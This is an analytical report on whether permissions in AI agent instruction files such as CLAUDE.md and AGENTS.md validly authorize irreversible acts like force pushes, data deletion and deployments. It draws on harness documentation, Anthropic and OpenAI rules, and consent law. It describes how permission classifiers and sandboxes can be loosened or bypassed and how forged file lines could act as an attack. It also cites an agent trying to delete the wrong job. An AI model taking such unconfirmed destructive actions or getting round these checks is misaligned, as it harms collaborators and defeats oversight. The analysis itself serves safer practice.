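# Standing Authorization of Irreversible Actions in AI Agent Instruction Files

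## Instruction files, irreversible actions and the question of advance permission

People who work with AI agents often keep a plain text file of instructions, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. Most of the instructions are routine, such as which command runs the tests, how to name a branch and which folder to leave alone. Some people also include permissions, such as a line allowing the agent to overwrite shared code history, delete data, release software to the public, spend money or send messages without asking. The agent may act on that line months later, in somebody else's session, and the action may be impossible to undo. Does the line still count as permission by then?

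### How the file reaches the model

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program adds the user's request to a longer text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model either produces a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the agent may run many commands without anyone watching.

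The harness is the program around the model. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, defines it as the software scaffold that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. A model alone only emits text, so the harness has to run the commands that the model writes. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that Claude can do anything they could do from the command line.

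The harness puts the instruction file into the prompt along with other material. Anthropic's *Give Claude context* compares the file to the briefing a capable new teammate gets on the first morning, and recommends storing it in the project's version control so that the whole team shares it. CLAUDE.md is Claude Code's instruction file. AGENTS.md is an open standard that more than 60 tools support, according to Pan's *CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md*.

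A project can have several of these files. Claude Code joins the personal file, the project's file and any organization-wide one, but loads a subfolder's file only when Claude works with something in that folder. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a similar chain for Codex, which joins files from the top of the project downward and stops adding them at 32 KiB by default. When subfolder files load later, an agent can read a permission before its exception, for example if the main file contains "delete stale records" and a subfolder's file contains "except in billing".

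Both harnesses insert the file as a user message. Bolin explains that every item in a Codex prompt has a role that determines its weight (system, developer, user and assistant, from highest to lowest), and that project instructions have the user role. According to Anthropic, Claude Code adds CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt. A line in the file therefore has roughly the same standing as something the user has just typed, even if the user has never read it. The line also has no date unless someone typed one, whereas Claude Code timestamps the notes that Claude writes for itself to show how current they are. Version control usually shows who changed a line in CLAUDE.md and when, but someone has to check.

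### Why a line in the file outlasts a remark

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness shortens a session that grows too long, a step known as context compaction. Codex replaces the conversation with a smaller list of items. Claude Code writes a summary, and Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

The project's main CLAUDE.md is better protected, because Claude Code rereads it from disk after compaction and restores it in full. Anthropic notes that files from subfolders are absorbed into the summary and return only when the agent next touches a matching file. A new session also loads the main file, although it doesn't carry over the old conversation.

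Suppose the file permits deployment, but the person running the session types "don't deploy until I've looked at it". Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that compaction can remove this kind of message. The restriction may then be gone, while the permission is restored in full. Anthropic recommends putting anything that must hold into an enforced rule. This is sound advice, but it helps only users who know that a restriction typed into the session can be lost.

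Withdrawing a permission can also take effect late. If someone deletes the line during a session, Claude Code works from the old text until the session is compacted, the user opens the file through the harness's memory command, or a new session starts.

### What the words request and what the harness allows

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules. The wording of CLAUDE.md affects what Claude attempts, but not which commands the rules allow. Those rules are set separately, and a user or administrator can mark a command as denied, requiring a prompt, or allowed. A denial overrides the other two.

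OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes Codex's sandbox, which limits what commands can technically access, from its approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, commands on a user's own machine have no network access and can write only within the current workspace. For exceptions, OpenAI offers rules that allow, require approval for or forbid commands based on their opening words. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* advises its users to set boundaries through configuration and rules, and to use AGENTS.md for behaviour and style.

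An enforced rule can be written as carelessly as a sentence in an instruction file. Anthropic gives the example of an allow rule for `devbox run *`, which covers running any command inside a development environment, including one that deletes everything in the current folder. The harness will allow that deletion, though whoever wrote the rule was probably thinking of the test suite.

Instruction files can also influence the harness's permission checks. Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, in which a separate model, the permission classifier, reviews proposed actions in place of a human. Anthropic says the actions it blocks by default include force pushes, production deployments and the irreversible destruction of files older than the session. But the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, so the same sentence can influence both the model that proposes an action and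 the model that reviews it. To prevent a shared repository from supplying its own exceptions, the classifier ignores its settings block when that block is in the project's settings files.

Users can also turn off most of these safeguards. Claude Code has a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts and safety checks, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments, and Codex has a flag that removes both the sandbox and approval requests. In those modes, the model's own judgment is the only check on most commands that an instruction file authorizes.

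### Five kinds of action, and who can undo them

In this report, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would take effort or money out of proportion to the task. Five kinds come up often in this context.

Git, the version control system most software teams use, stores work as a chain of saved states called commits. An ordinary push to a shared server fails if it would drop commits already there. A **force push** turns that check off and, as Atlassian explains, overwrites the server's version, including anything a teammate has pushed in the meantime, with the local one. A safer variant, `--force-with-lease`, guards against overwriting work the person pushing hasn't seen.

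Commits lost to a force push often survive somewhere. GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits* recommends asking a collaborator who still has the commit to push it to a new branch. In the forum thread *Recover commits deleted by force push*, a user who had never downloaded the two missing commits got them back with help from GitHub's support staff, who explained that knowing the last commit before the push was enough. GitHub seems to keep such orphaned commits for good, judging by *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, in which Brizinov searched force pushes going back to 2020 and found leaked credentials worth $25,000 in bug bounties. A force push is therefore a poor way to hide a secret. A private server may have no such archive, and Git's cleanup eventually discards commits that no branch refers to. Wizard Zines grades the outcome as annoying if the commit is easy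 to find, a nightmare if it is hard to find, and a disaster if it has been deleted.

Deleting a file from the command line usually bypasses the desktop's recycle bin. If Git already holds a committed copy, anyone with the repository can restore the file. If it was never committed, there may be nothing to restore. Claude Code takes snapshots before it edits files, and the runner can rewind to them, but Anthropic says these checkpoints cannot cover databases or other remote systems. Recovering a database requires a backup that survives the deletion and somebody with access to it. If the backups share a storage volume with the live data, an agent that deletes the volume permanently deletes both. If there is a copy at another provider, recovery takes an afternoon, and only the data added since the last backup is lost.

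Deploying to production means releasing a new version of the software to its real users. Operators can normally roll back by deploying the previous version, sometimes within minutes, but this doesn't undo what the new version did while it was running. It may have shown customers one another's records or charged them twice. Some releases also change the structure of the database, and if that change drops a column, reinstalling the old code doesn't restore the column's contents.

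Recovering a payment mostly depends on someone outside the team. A merchant can refund a card purchase, and the cardholder's bank can sometimes contest it. Reversing a settled bank transfer to the wrong account usually requires the recipient's cooperation. No institution can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer. Even if the money is returned, the team may still face fees, a missed deadline or a contract formed by the payment.

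A delivered email sits on a server that the recipient controls. Some workplace systems let senders recall unread messages within the same organization, and many chat tools let people delete their posts. A follow-up message can correct a false statement but can't undo the disclosure of confidential information.

The command alone seldom determines whether an action is reversible. Running `git push --force` is close to harmless on a branch that only one person uses, if the host keeps overwritten commits. On a self-hosted server, the same command permanently destroys work if the only other copy was on a laptop that has since been wiped. The person who writes the permission knows the command but not yet the circumstances in which it will run, and the people who could repair the damage, such as a collaborator, a hosting company or a bank, often have no part in the session.

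### A line from March

An engineer might add these instructions to a project's CLAUDE.md in March: "Force-push, clean up old data and deploy when tests pass. Do not ask." In November, a colleague opens a session in the same repository and gives the agent a task. The harness loads the instructions, and the agent acts on them.

The engineer is the author, the colleague is the runner, and anyone who bears the result is an affected party, such as another developer with work on the branch or a customer whose records looked old. The same people can fill all three roles, as may well have been the case in March on a small project, and perhaps "old data" meant test records that everybody on the project would have recognized. The sentence records none of this, and it leaves unclear whether "when tests pass" applies to all three acts or only to the deployment. An agent that has to find "old data" in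 November must infer the target, which is a known weakness of agents. Anthropic reports that one agent, asked to cancel "my job", chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

Regular maintenance might have caught the line. Anthropic's help page suggests a quarterly skim because "outdated instructions are worse than none", and two of these reviews should have fallen between March and November. Claude Code also has an audit command that checks for instructions written for older models, references to missing files or commands, and contradictions between files. The audit could miss the March line, which may have none of these defects and still describe a project that no longer exists.

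### What "valid" can mean

If the colleague asks afterwards whether the agent had valid permission, the question could be about three different things.

The question could be whether the engineer who wrote the file permitted this act and had the authority to permit it. The answer depends on what the engineer meant and knew, and on whose data and money were at stake.

Or the question could be about reliance, meaning whether the agent is right to act on the line given what it can see in November. Consent and justified reliance can each exist without the other. The engineer may have meant the permission to cover this exact branch, but the agent should still stop if it sees a stranger's commits there. Or she may have withdrawn the permission in June and told everyone without updating the file, and an agent that acts on the line with no sign of the change has made an understandable mistake.

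The remaining sense is enforcement, which is whether the software will allow the action. That depends on the colleague's settings and is a poor guide to the other two senses. With auto mode on, the classifier may block a force push that everybody on the team wanted, while a harness with prompts and checks off will run a deletion that nobody agreed to.

There are three competing answers on consent and reliance. The most permissive is that a file can authorize anything its author could approve in person. This fits common sense, since people often leave instructions for one another, and a permission does not obviously lose its force because it was written early. However, an engineer who writes "force-push this branch" into a file in March cannot check the branch as it will be in November, which they could do if they approved the push then.

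At the other extreme, an instruction file can never authorize an irreversible action, and the agent needs a person's confirmation for each one just before taking it. This rule protects against what the file's author could not foresee. It also rules out leaving an agent to finish a release overnight, and it assumes that people will think before they answer. Because reversibility depends on the setting, the agent also has to find out where the backups are before it knows whether the rule applies.

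The remaining answer is that a file can authorize irreversible acts, but only within limits. This answer is the easiest to agree with but the hardest to state, because it has to specify which acts and targets the permission covers, whose losses it allows, how long it lasts, and what change of circumstances ends it. "Delete preview databases older than 30 days, until the end of June" is at least an attempt to set some of these limits. "Clean up old data" sets none, and by November even the engineer might have trouble saying what it covered.

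## What AI developers' published rules let a file authorize

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance on when their agents should stop and ask, but it conflicts on whether the engineer's line from March is sufficient authorization. Anthropic's instructions to Claude Code treat a permission in CLAUDE.md as sufficient. Its documentation for auto mode requires the user to name the exact act and doesn't specify whether naming it in a file counts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives project files some authority but tells the model to ask for clarification when following them could cause serious damage.

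### The exception in Claude Code's prompt

At the start of a session, Claude Code sends the model a system prompt, which contains instructions from Anthropic and comes before anything the user has written. Outsiders have publicly posted copies of the part that covers risky actions, and *Executing Actions with Care* reproduces the spring 2026 text.

By default, Claude may edit files and run tests freely because these actions are local and easy to reverse. Before doing anything that is hard to reverse or affects shared systems, it should describe the action and ask. Anthropic's examples include deleting branches, dropping database tables, force-pushing and sending email. Pausing to ask takes little time, while lost work or an unintended message can do serious damage.

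Under Anthropic's rules, a user who approves a git push once has not approved it in all contexts, so Claude must always confirm first "unless actions are authorized in advance in durable instructions like CLAUDE.md files". Advance approval of this kind is standing authorization almost by definition. Anthropic sets no condition about who wrote the file, how long ago, or whether the person running the session has read it.

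A sentence in an instruction file counts for more than someone's earlier approval of a single push, probably because that approval answered a question about one push and the agent could only guess that it covered the next. The engineer who wrote "force-push" in CLAUDE.md meant to cover future pushes, though she knew less about each one than someone approving it with the branch in front of them.

The exception covers only "the scope specified, not beyond." The March line specifies its scope poorly. "Force-push" names an operation but no branch, so Claude could take it to cover every branch in the repository or only the kind the engineer had in mind. "Clean up old data" specifies almost nothing, so a cautious agent would still ask before deleting anything, despite "Do not ask". "Deploy when tests pass" is the best of the three because it sets a condition the agent can check, but it doesn't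 specify which tests or which environment.

An agent still has duties even when a permission is well specified. If a user tells Claude to work more autonomously, Claude may act without asking for confirmation, but it should still attend to risks and consequences. If it finds unfamiliar files or branches, it should investigate before overwriting them, since they may be someone's work in progress. So an agent that finds someone else's commits has to look into them before overwriting them, whatever CLAUDE.md permits.

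Anthropic also tells Claude to match its actions to what the user requested. If the colleague asks only for a spelling correction on the login page, permission to deploy is a poor reason to deploy. The March line also makes this less clear, because "deploy when tests pass" can equally be read as a permission or an order.

This account is based on the spring wording, which Anthropic may have changed. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, a collection extracted from the program's code, tracks the prompts through 216 versions up to 22 June 2026 and describes more than 500 pieces of text as "constantly changing". The spring copy is good evidence of how Anthropic approached the problem but weaker evidence of what Claude Code sends in December, so a team that relies on the exception should check the version it runs.

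### Auto mode's four tiers

In auto mode the permission classifier also has to approve the act, and it works from a separate set of rules. Anthropic arranges them in four tiers:

- `hard_deny` rules block an action whatever the user wants. The built-in one concerns sending data out of the organization.
- `soft_deny` rules block destructive actions such as force pushes and production deployments, unless an exception or the user's intent clears them.
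- `allow` rules are the exceptions to soft blocks.
- Explicit user intent clears any soft block that remains. Anthropic looks for this intent in "the user's message", which has to spell out the particular act that Claude is going to perform.

General requests don't count as explicit intent. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. The built-in rule for Git requires the user to name both the destructive operation and its target. Besides force pushes, it covers deleting remote branches, tags or releases, and rewriting history on the server.

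Even if the colleague had typed the March line into the session herself, the classifier might well have stopped all three actions. "Force-push" would still not be enough, because it doesn't specify a target. "Clean up old data" is very close to Anthropic's example of a request that is too general. "Deploy when tests pass" comes closer, but a production deployment is a soft block and the line doesn't mention production.

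A harness update can also change the effect of a line in an instruction file, even if nobody edits the file. Since version 2.1.211, auto mode has been less strict than before, allowing ordinary pushes by default to any branch of the working repository except one called `production` or `release`. The classifier may treat a push to one of those as a deployment. If a team deploys by pushing to a branch, the branch's name could therefore determine whether the agent's push is allowed.

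### Does a permission in CLAUDE.md count as the user's intent?

Anthropic's auto mode documentation doesn't specify whether CLAUDE.md can authorize an irreversible action. It arguably can, because the file reaches the model as a user message and so could technically count as part of "the user's message." The spring prompt also treats the file as a proper place to give permission in advance.

The stronger case seems to be that CLAUDE.md cannot give standing authorization for irreversible actions. Anthropic's example of how the file affects the classifier is a prohibition, "never force push". For permitting actions, Anthropic directs users to methods other than CLAUDE.md. They can add an `allow` rule for a command that should run without review from now on. For a one-off action that the classifier has blocked, they can state their intent in the next message and let Claude retry.

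Anthropic does not let a repository supply its own auto mode settings, which also suggests that a permission in CLAUDE.md does not count as explicit intent. CLAUDE.md is usually in the same repository, so if the permission did count, anyone who could edit the file could write in prose what Anthropic refuses to accept as a setting. Anthropic probably would not leave that gap on purpose, but it could still exist. The safest assumption is that a permission in CLAUDE.md may influence the classifier's decision but does not guarantee it.

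The documented place for standing permission is an `allow` rule in the user's own settings. Anthropic's two sample rules are much better than the March line because each names a place and includes a reason why a mistake there would do little harm, so a later reader can check whether the reason still holds. One permits deployment to a staging environment because it is isolated from production and resets every night. The other permits writing to a storage bucket whose contents expire after seven days.

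A user who writes a `soft_deny` list in the settings without the marker `"$defaults"` removes every built-in soft block, including the ones on force pushes and production deployments. A developer's personal `allow` rule can also override an organization's soft block. To rule out an action completely, an administrator has to use a deny rule in the organization's managed settings.

A sentence in the file could also become an enforced rule. Claude Code has a setup command that reads the project's CLAUDE.md, along with configuration files and recent commands, and drafts auto mode settings. The draft mostly describes trusted infrastructure but sometimes includes rules. The user accepts or discards the whole draft, and Claude Code saves an accepted draft in that user's personal settings, which apply across projects. A colleague who accepts a long draft without reading it closely could turn the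 engineer's casual permission into an `allow` rule in their own settings. This is an inference from how the parts fit together, but it is a good reason to read the draft.

Even when a permission is precise, the classifier has limited information, because it reads the user's messages and the commands that Claude runs but not the output of those commands. If Claude lists the recent commits and a stranger's name appears, the classifier doesn't see it. The classifier can check that somebody named the branch, but Claude has to check whether the branch still contains what that person thought it did.

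### What OpenAI asks of a project file

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles on autonomy and side effects to the Model Spec in September 2025, and in October clarified that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority.

The October 2025 Spec adds two levels to the ranking of system, developer and user messages: root rules, which nobody can override, at the top, and weak defaults at the bottom. Text that the model retrieves with a tool has no authority of its own, but a user can implicitly give it some. In OpenAI's example, a user asks a coding assistant to implement a feature, and the assistant should act in line with the project's AGENTS and README files.

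The model should follow a file's instructions when they are clearly intended and low risk, and ignore them when they are clearly unrelated to the task. If an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects, the model should ask for clarification. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and state its assumption. It should also consider how much the user is likely to know about and control the text. An AGENTS.md file in the current directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder.

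If the engineer's line were in AGENTS.md and the colleague asked for a new feature, the agent should follow the file's testing instructions without comment but ask before force-pushing or deleting old data. The colleague may never have seen the line, and the damage could be serious. The words "do not ask" can't settle the matter, because they are part of the text whose authority is in doubt.

Codex complicates this because its harness normally inserts AGENTS.md into the prompt with the user role instead of leaving the model to open it with a tool. Read literally, the Spec then gives the March line the full authority of a user. OpenAI still tells the model to lean towards asking before costly actions when an instruction's origin is unclear. It asks for the same care when irreversible instructions are buried in material the user might not have noticed, which fits an old line in a long file.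 A later instruction at the same level also replaces an earlier one, so the colleague's "don't deploy until I've looked at it" overrides the file as long as compaction doesn't remove that message from the context.

### A scope with an end

Of the two companies' rules, OpenAI's rule on autonomy comes closest to a theory of advance permission. Requiring confirmation for every step would be impractical, so the 2025 Spec lets the assistant act alone within a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy". The scope defines which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval.

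In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant first proposes a scope, including a total budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings, and waits for the user to agree. OpenAI recommends recording scopes in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When it expires, the assistant stops acting until somebody confirms a new scope.

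The March line hardly counts as a scope by this standard. It has no cost limit or end date, and it's hard to call it mutually understood when the colleague took no part in it. Adding a date would fix only one of these faults. OpenAI sets no maximum for the timer, so a team could presumably choose a year, which would comply with the rule's wording but do little to serve its purpose.

It is less clear how the timer would apply to an instruction file. The file itself may set the scope, in which case a permission without an end date is defective from the start. Alternatively, each session may set a new scope, shaped partly by the file. The timer would then stop a particular job after a few hours, but the permission would return the next time the harness loaded the file. OpenAI's examples concern single tasks, which favours the second interpretation.

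Under OpenAI's companion rule on side effects, the model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest archiving them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. This user owns the mailbox, is present, and has given a time range. The engineer's instruction to "clean up old data" lacks all three advantages, so an agent that follows the example would have even more reason to check first.

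In the same rule, OpenAI recommends steps that make the question less urgent: a backup before an irreversible step, a successful dry run, and a record of what the agent did and how to reverse it. An agent that moves old records to an archive has done most of what the engineer wanted, and the colleague can still get them back. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, because people may get used to approving everything.

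OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets an agent make purchases with a saved card, subject to the user's approval. *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, describes the approval step, which was introduced in November 2026. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with a biometric check such as a face scan. An instruction file can't complete that check, but an agent with another way to pay, such as a company card number in a configuration file, doesn't have to use Wallet.

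The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The 2025 version admits that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI replaced that text on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. OpenAI also revised its guidance on side effects, according to the release note reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

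The most important change here is that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level, which nobody can override, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz (2026) identified the change by comparing the two versions of the Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He regrets the move, though he reports that Claude Opus thought it made no functional difference, given what users could already do.

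The new text could somewhat change the effect of "Do not ask". Under the 2025 text, that instruction could not remove the model's duty to minimize irreversible side effects, but now an explicit instruction from the user can. A colleague who types "delete them all, I don't need a backup" has plainly given one. A sentence that someone else wrote in March is less clearly an explicit instruction from the user, even if the harness labels it as coming from the user.

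Other changes favour checking. Mowshowitz reports that, under the new Spec, the model should check with a person who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and should not get round a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly. He considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 passages on AGENTS files and the shutdown timer are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though their exact wording may have changed.

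### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic also has a more general document, the constitution, which describes the character and judgment it hopes Claude will have. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution acknowledges that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task. It encourages Claude to find ways to keep working, such as by asking a question while it continues or by making choices that people can reverse. It treats destructive actions differently, because the moment just before one is generally when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

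The constitution's advice to pause and ask is in slight tension with the exception in Claude Code's prompt, which lets a durable instruction replace the pause. The two are compatible if a good permission makes asking less useful. Asking would add little if the instruction is "delete preview databases older than 30 days" and the agent has found exactly that. But if the instruction is "clean up old data" and the agent has found a table of customer invoices, asking could prevent a disaster, and the constitution's advice applies in full.

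### Where the rules agree and conflict

Both companies agree that vague words authorize very little, and both illustrate this with "clean up", the verb the engineer used. Anthropic's example is "clean up the repo". OpenAI describes a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

The developers also expect the agent to keep checking what it is about to change. Claude Code should investigate unfamiliar work before overwriting it. OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where necessary. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes how an agent with underspecified instructions has to fill in details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

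The rules conflict on whether a permission in the file is enough for the agent to act without asking. Under the spring prompt, a permission in CLAUDE.md is enough, within its scope and with no end date. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the model should seek clarification if it is unclear whether the instruction was intended and the consequences could be serious. If a repository has the same line permitting force pushes in both CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, one agent could therefore force-push while the other asks first. In auto mode, the classifier may still block the first agent's push, even though the prompt permits it.

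### Why a prohibition binds more easily than a permission

The instruction "never force push" doesn't raise this uncertainty. Anthropic says that this line in CLAUDE.md steers both Claude and the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't require the author to name a branch. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, obeying such a line is usually low risk, so the agent can follow it without asking for clarification. The same rules call for clarification when the line is "force-push without asking".

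Much of the difference between a prohibition and a permission lies in what happens if the line is wrong. An outdated prohibition usually delays someone, and the colleague can lift it once the agent reports that it has stopped. An agent that relies on an outdated permission can destroy a teammate's work before anyone knows the permission was used.

Attackers can also forge instructions. Adding "deploy without asking" to a project's file may let them release malicious code, while adding "never deploy" only creates a nuisance. An agent that obeys every prohibition in the file but questions dangerous permissions is exposed mainly to the nuisance, and it doesn't need to find out who wrote each line.

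A prohibition also loses less meaning than a permission when details are missing. "Never force push" covers every branch, including branches that don't exist yet. An author who permits a force push probably has reasons that depend on the branch, who else is using it and whether a copy exists elsewhere. If she leaves those facts out, the agent has to guess them.

A prohibition can also cause irreversible harm, because sometimes doing nothing is dangerous. "Never deploy on a Friday" is usually a sensible rule, but it could delay a tested fix for a security hole that attackers are already using. "Never delete customer data" could make a company miss a legal deadline for erasing someone's records. The agent should still follow the rule in these cases, but it should quickly tell a person what harm the delay could cause.

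A prohibition in the file influences the model and the classifier, but either can make a mistake, so the prohibition doesn't guarantee that the action is blocked. An action that must never happen still needs a deny rule, which Anthropic does not let the classifier or the user's messages override.

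## Which acts and whose interests a standing authorization covers

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their agents to stay within the scope of a permission, but give them little guidance on how to determine that scope when the wording is unclear. Philosophers and lawyers have worked on that problem for much longer, mostly in cases about houses, surgery and bank accounts. In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) defines scope as the range of actions that people permit by consenting.

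A person who approves one force push is approving it for a particular branch with particular commits. If she permits force pushes in general, she has only described what she allows, and her permission may cover anything that fits the description, including cases she never pictured.

US agency law, which covers people who act for others, recognizes both kinds of permission. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarizes it, and courts treat the summary as an authority although no legislature passed it. Under one of its rules, a principal, the person for whom an agent acts, can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The consent must concern either a specific act or a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. The rule is about conflicts of interest, so it doesn't govern a deleted database,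 but its conditions are still useful. For instance, nobody would expect an agent fixing a login page to delete customer invoices, whatever instructions the file contains about old data.

### What the engineer meant and what she wrote

Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, explains the rival accounts of scope using the example of a summer home. The owner tells a friend that she may stay there while the owner is away, and the question is whether the friend may also bring her partner or her dog.

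On the mental account, the friend may bring the dog only if the owner intends to release her from her duty not to. Supporters of this view appeal to autonomy, arguing that consent matters because it lets people control what others may do, and that they can do this most easily if only their own will counts. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend the view that consent is simply an attitude, which can exist without being communicated. If they are right, the March line covers only what the engineer had in mind in March. If she meant only her own branches, an agent that force-pushes any other branch has no permission, even if the words plainly seem to give it.

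The successful communication account also requires the friend to understand that the owner means to permit the dog. Its supporters argue that people control others' behaviour through consent only if the others act because of it. For an instruction file, the permission would then cover only what the engineer meant to permit and a reader understood her to permit. It is also unclear whose understanding counts, since the agent reads the line in November and the colleague may not.

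Dougherty rejects both accounts, partly because of cases where the person consenting is mistaken. Suppose the owner tells the friend to bring her dog, thinking it is a golden retriever, when it is actually a Labrador. The owner never intended to permit a Labrador. Woodard accepts that the Labrador may still come, even if the owner privately wanted no Labradors, because the public meaning of the words prevails over a private intention. By the same reasoning, an engineer who writes "force-push without asking" can't complain afterwards that she was thinking only of her own branches, unless the reader had other evidence of that.

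Dougherty's own account makes such evidence decisive. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, reproduces the principle, which has three conditions:

- The person has consented and has not taken it back.
- The reliable evidence already available sufficiently supports the interpretation that they meant the consent to cover this act.
- The evidence that the other party would have after making the inquiries they ought to make supports it too.

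In deciding what an authorization covers, no source of evidence has priority, so conventions and earlier exchanges count alongside the words. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding would do, so the same words cover less when the act is irreversible. "Force-push" may be ample evidence that the agent is authorized to overwrite a scratch branch it created an hour ago, but it is weak evidence for overwriting a release branch on a private server with no archive, especially if the agent hasn't checked who else commits there.

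Ichikawa objects that this merges the question of what someone consented to with the question of whether the other person has made sure of it. Suppose a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether she means to agree to a biopsy. Dougherty's principle puts the biopsy outside her consent until the doctor has better evidence. Ichikawa finds it strange that the biopsy would then come within her consent if the doctor learned more about how she speaks, although she had done nothing in the meantime. Ichikawa holds that the patient either consented when she spoke or didn't, and that the doctor has a separate duty to make sure. If she did consent, a doctor who skips the check treats her carelessly but doesn't assault her.

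This disagreement mainly affects how people judge a force push afterwards, because the agent should check beforehand either way. Suppose the agent overwrites a branch without checking, and the engineer says this is exactly what she meant. Dougherty would say the push was unauthorized, even though the engineer welcomed it, while Ichikawa would call it authorized but reckless. Ichikawa's description seems better because it separates the engineer's consent from the agent's reliance on it. A team reviewing the incident would then know that the agent's failure to check still needs fixing.

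Woodard's more practical complaint is that the principle gives people little guidance. To apply it, they have to gather conventions, context and history, and then judge which evidence a reasonable person must accept. An AI agent can gather this material quickly, reading six months of commit history in seconds, and may find that the engineer only ever force-pushed her own branches. Judging the evidence is harder, and two people who disagree about what "old data" reasonably meant may still disagree after reading the same history.

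### How agency law interprets an instruction

Agency law gives a similar answer. Section 2.02 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) quotes, lets an agent do what the principal has designated or implied, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. The agent's authority depends on how it reasonably understands the principal when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, it must use that meaning. Otherwise it must interpret the word as a reasonable person in its position would in that context. So if a note elsewhere in the repository defines "old data" as the contents of the test folder, an agent that has read the note can't rely on a broader meaning.

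In Open Casebook's examples, someone delivering a package across the country may buy fuel at the principal's expense. Someone hired to buy rare books may sign a purchase contract, but not one that waives the buyer's right to a trial over an unrelated grievance. The Colorado Bar Association's *Fresquez v. Trinidad Inn* summarizes a ruling on a similar question, whether a relative or other representative who may sign a patient's admission papers for a care facility may also accept an arbitration agreement. The representative may do so only if the patient granted an unlimited power of attorney or specific authority to accept one.

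Implied authority can also expand what an agent may do. If the colleague asks the agent to combine five commits into one and update the server's copy, the agent has to force push to that branch, because an ordinary push would fail. Agency law would probably imply permission for this even if no file mentioned force pushes. Auto mode might still block it, because it requires the user to name both the operation and its target.

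Agents have to interpret even detailed instructions. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, cites the Restatement's comment that an agent must still decide what to do at the time of acting, even when the principal's language is detailed and clear. Sometimes the agent must ask for clarification, though asking has drawbacks and can undermine the value of delegating. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, because this makes them more likely to ask.

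Vagueness can also be deliberate. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who observes that a principal may leave an instruction open because the agent will be better placed to decide later, or because nobody could list every contingency in advance. The engineer may have written "old data" for one of these reasons, and an agent that ignored the phrase would frustrate her. But she can let the agent judge which records are old and list them without also letting it destroy them.

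### Acts that require express words

The law requires the principal to authorize some acts explicitly. A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorizes another to manage their property or affairs, often for years. Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute for US states, lists acts that need an express grant, even if a general grant covers everything the principal could do in person. The list in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) includes making a gift, changing a beneficiary, revoking a living trust and delegating the authority.

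The rule exists because these acts can put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. The Act allows them if the principal explicitly authorizes them, because they can be useful. For instance, a family may want annual gifts to continue.

General authority over real estate includes selling a house, which is hard to undo, so irreversibility alone doesn't explain the list. A sale brings in money, whereas a gift leaves the estate smaller. If developers applied the same idea to instruction files, they would be strictest about acts that destroy something and bring nothing in return, such as deleting records or overwriting commits.

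The express-grant rule is less demanding than auto mode's. The principal has to name the kind of act but not each gift, and the authority covers property the principal acquires later. Under this rule, an instruction that names "force-push" would be express enough even for a branch created after the instruction was written. "Clean up old data" would probably fail because it doesn't mention deletion.

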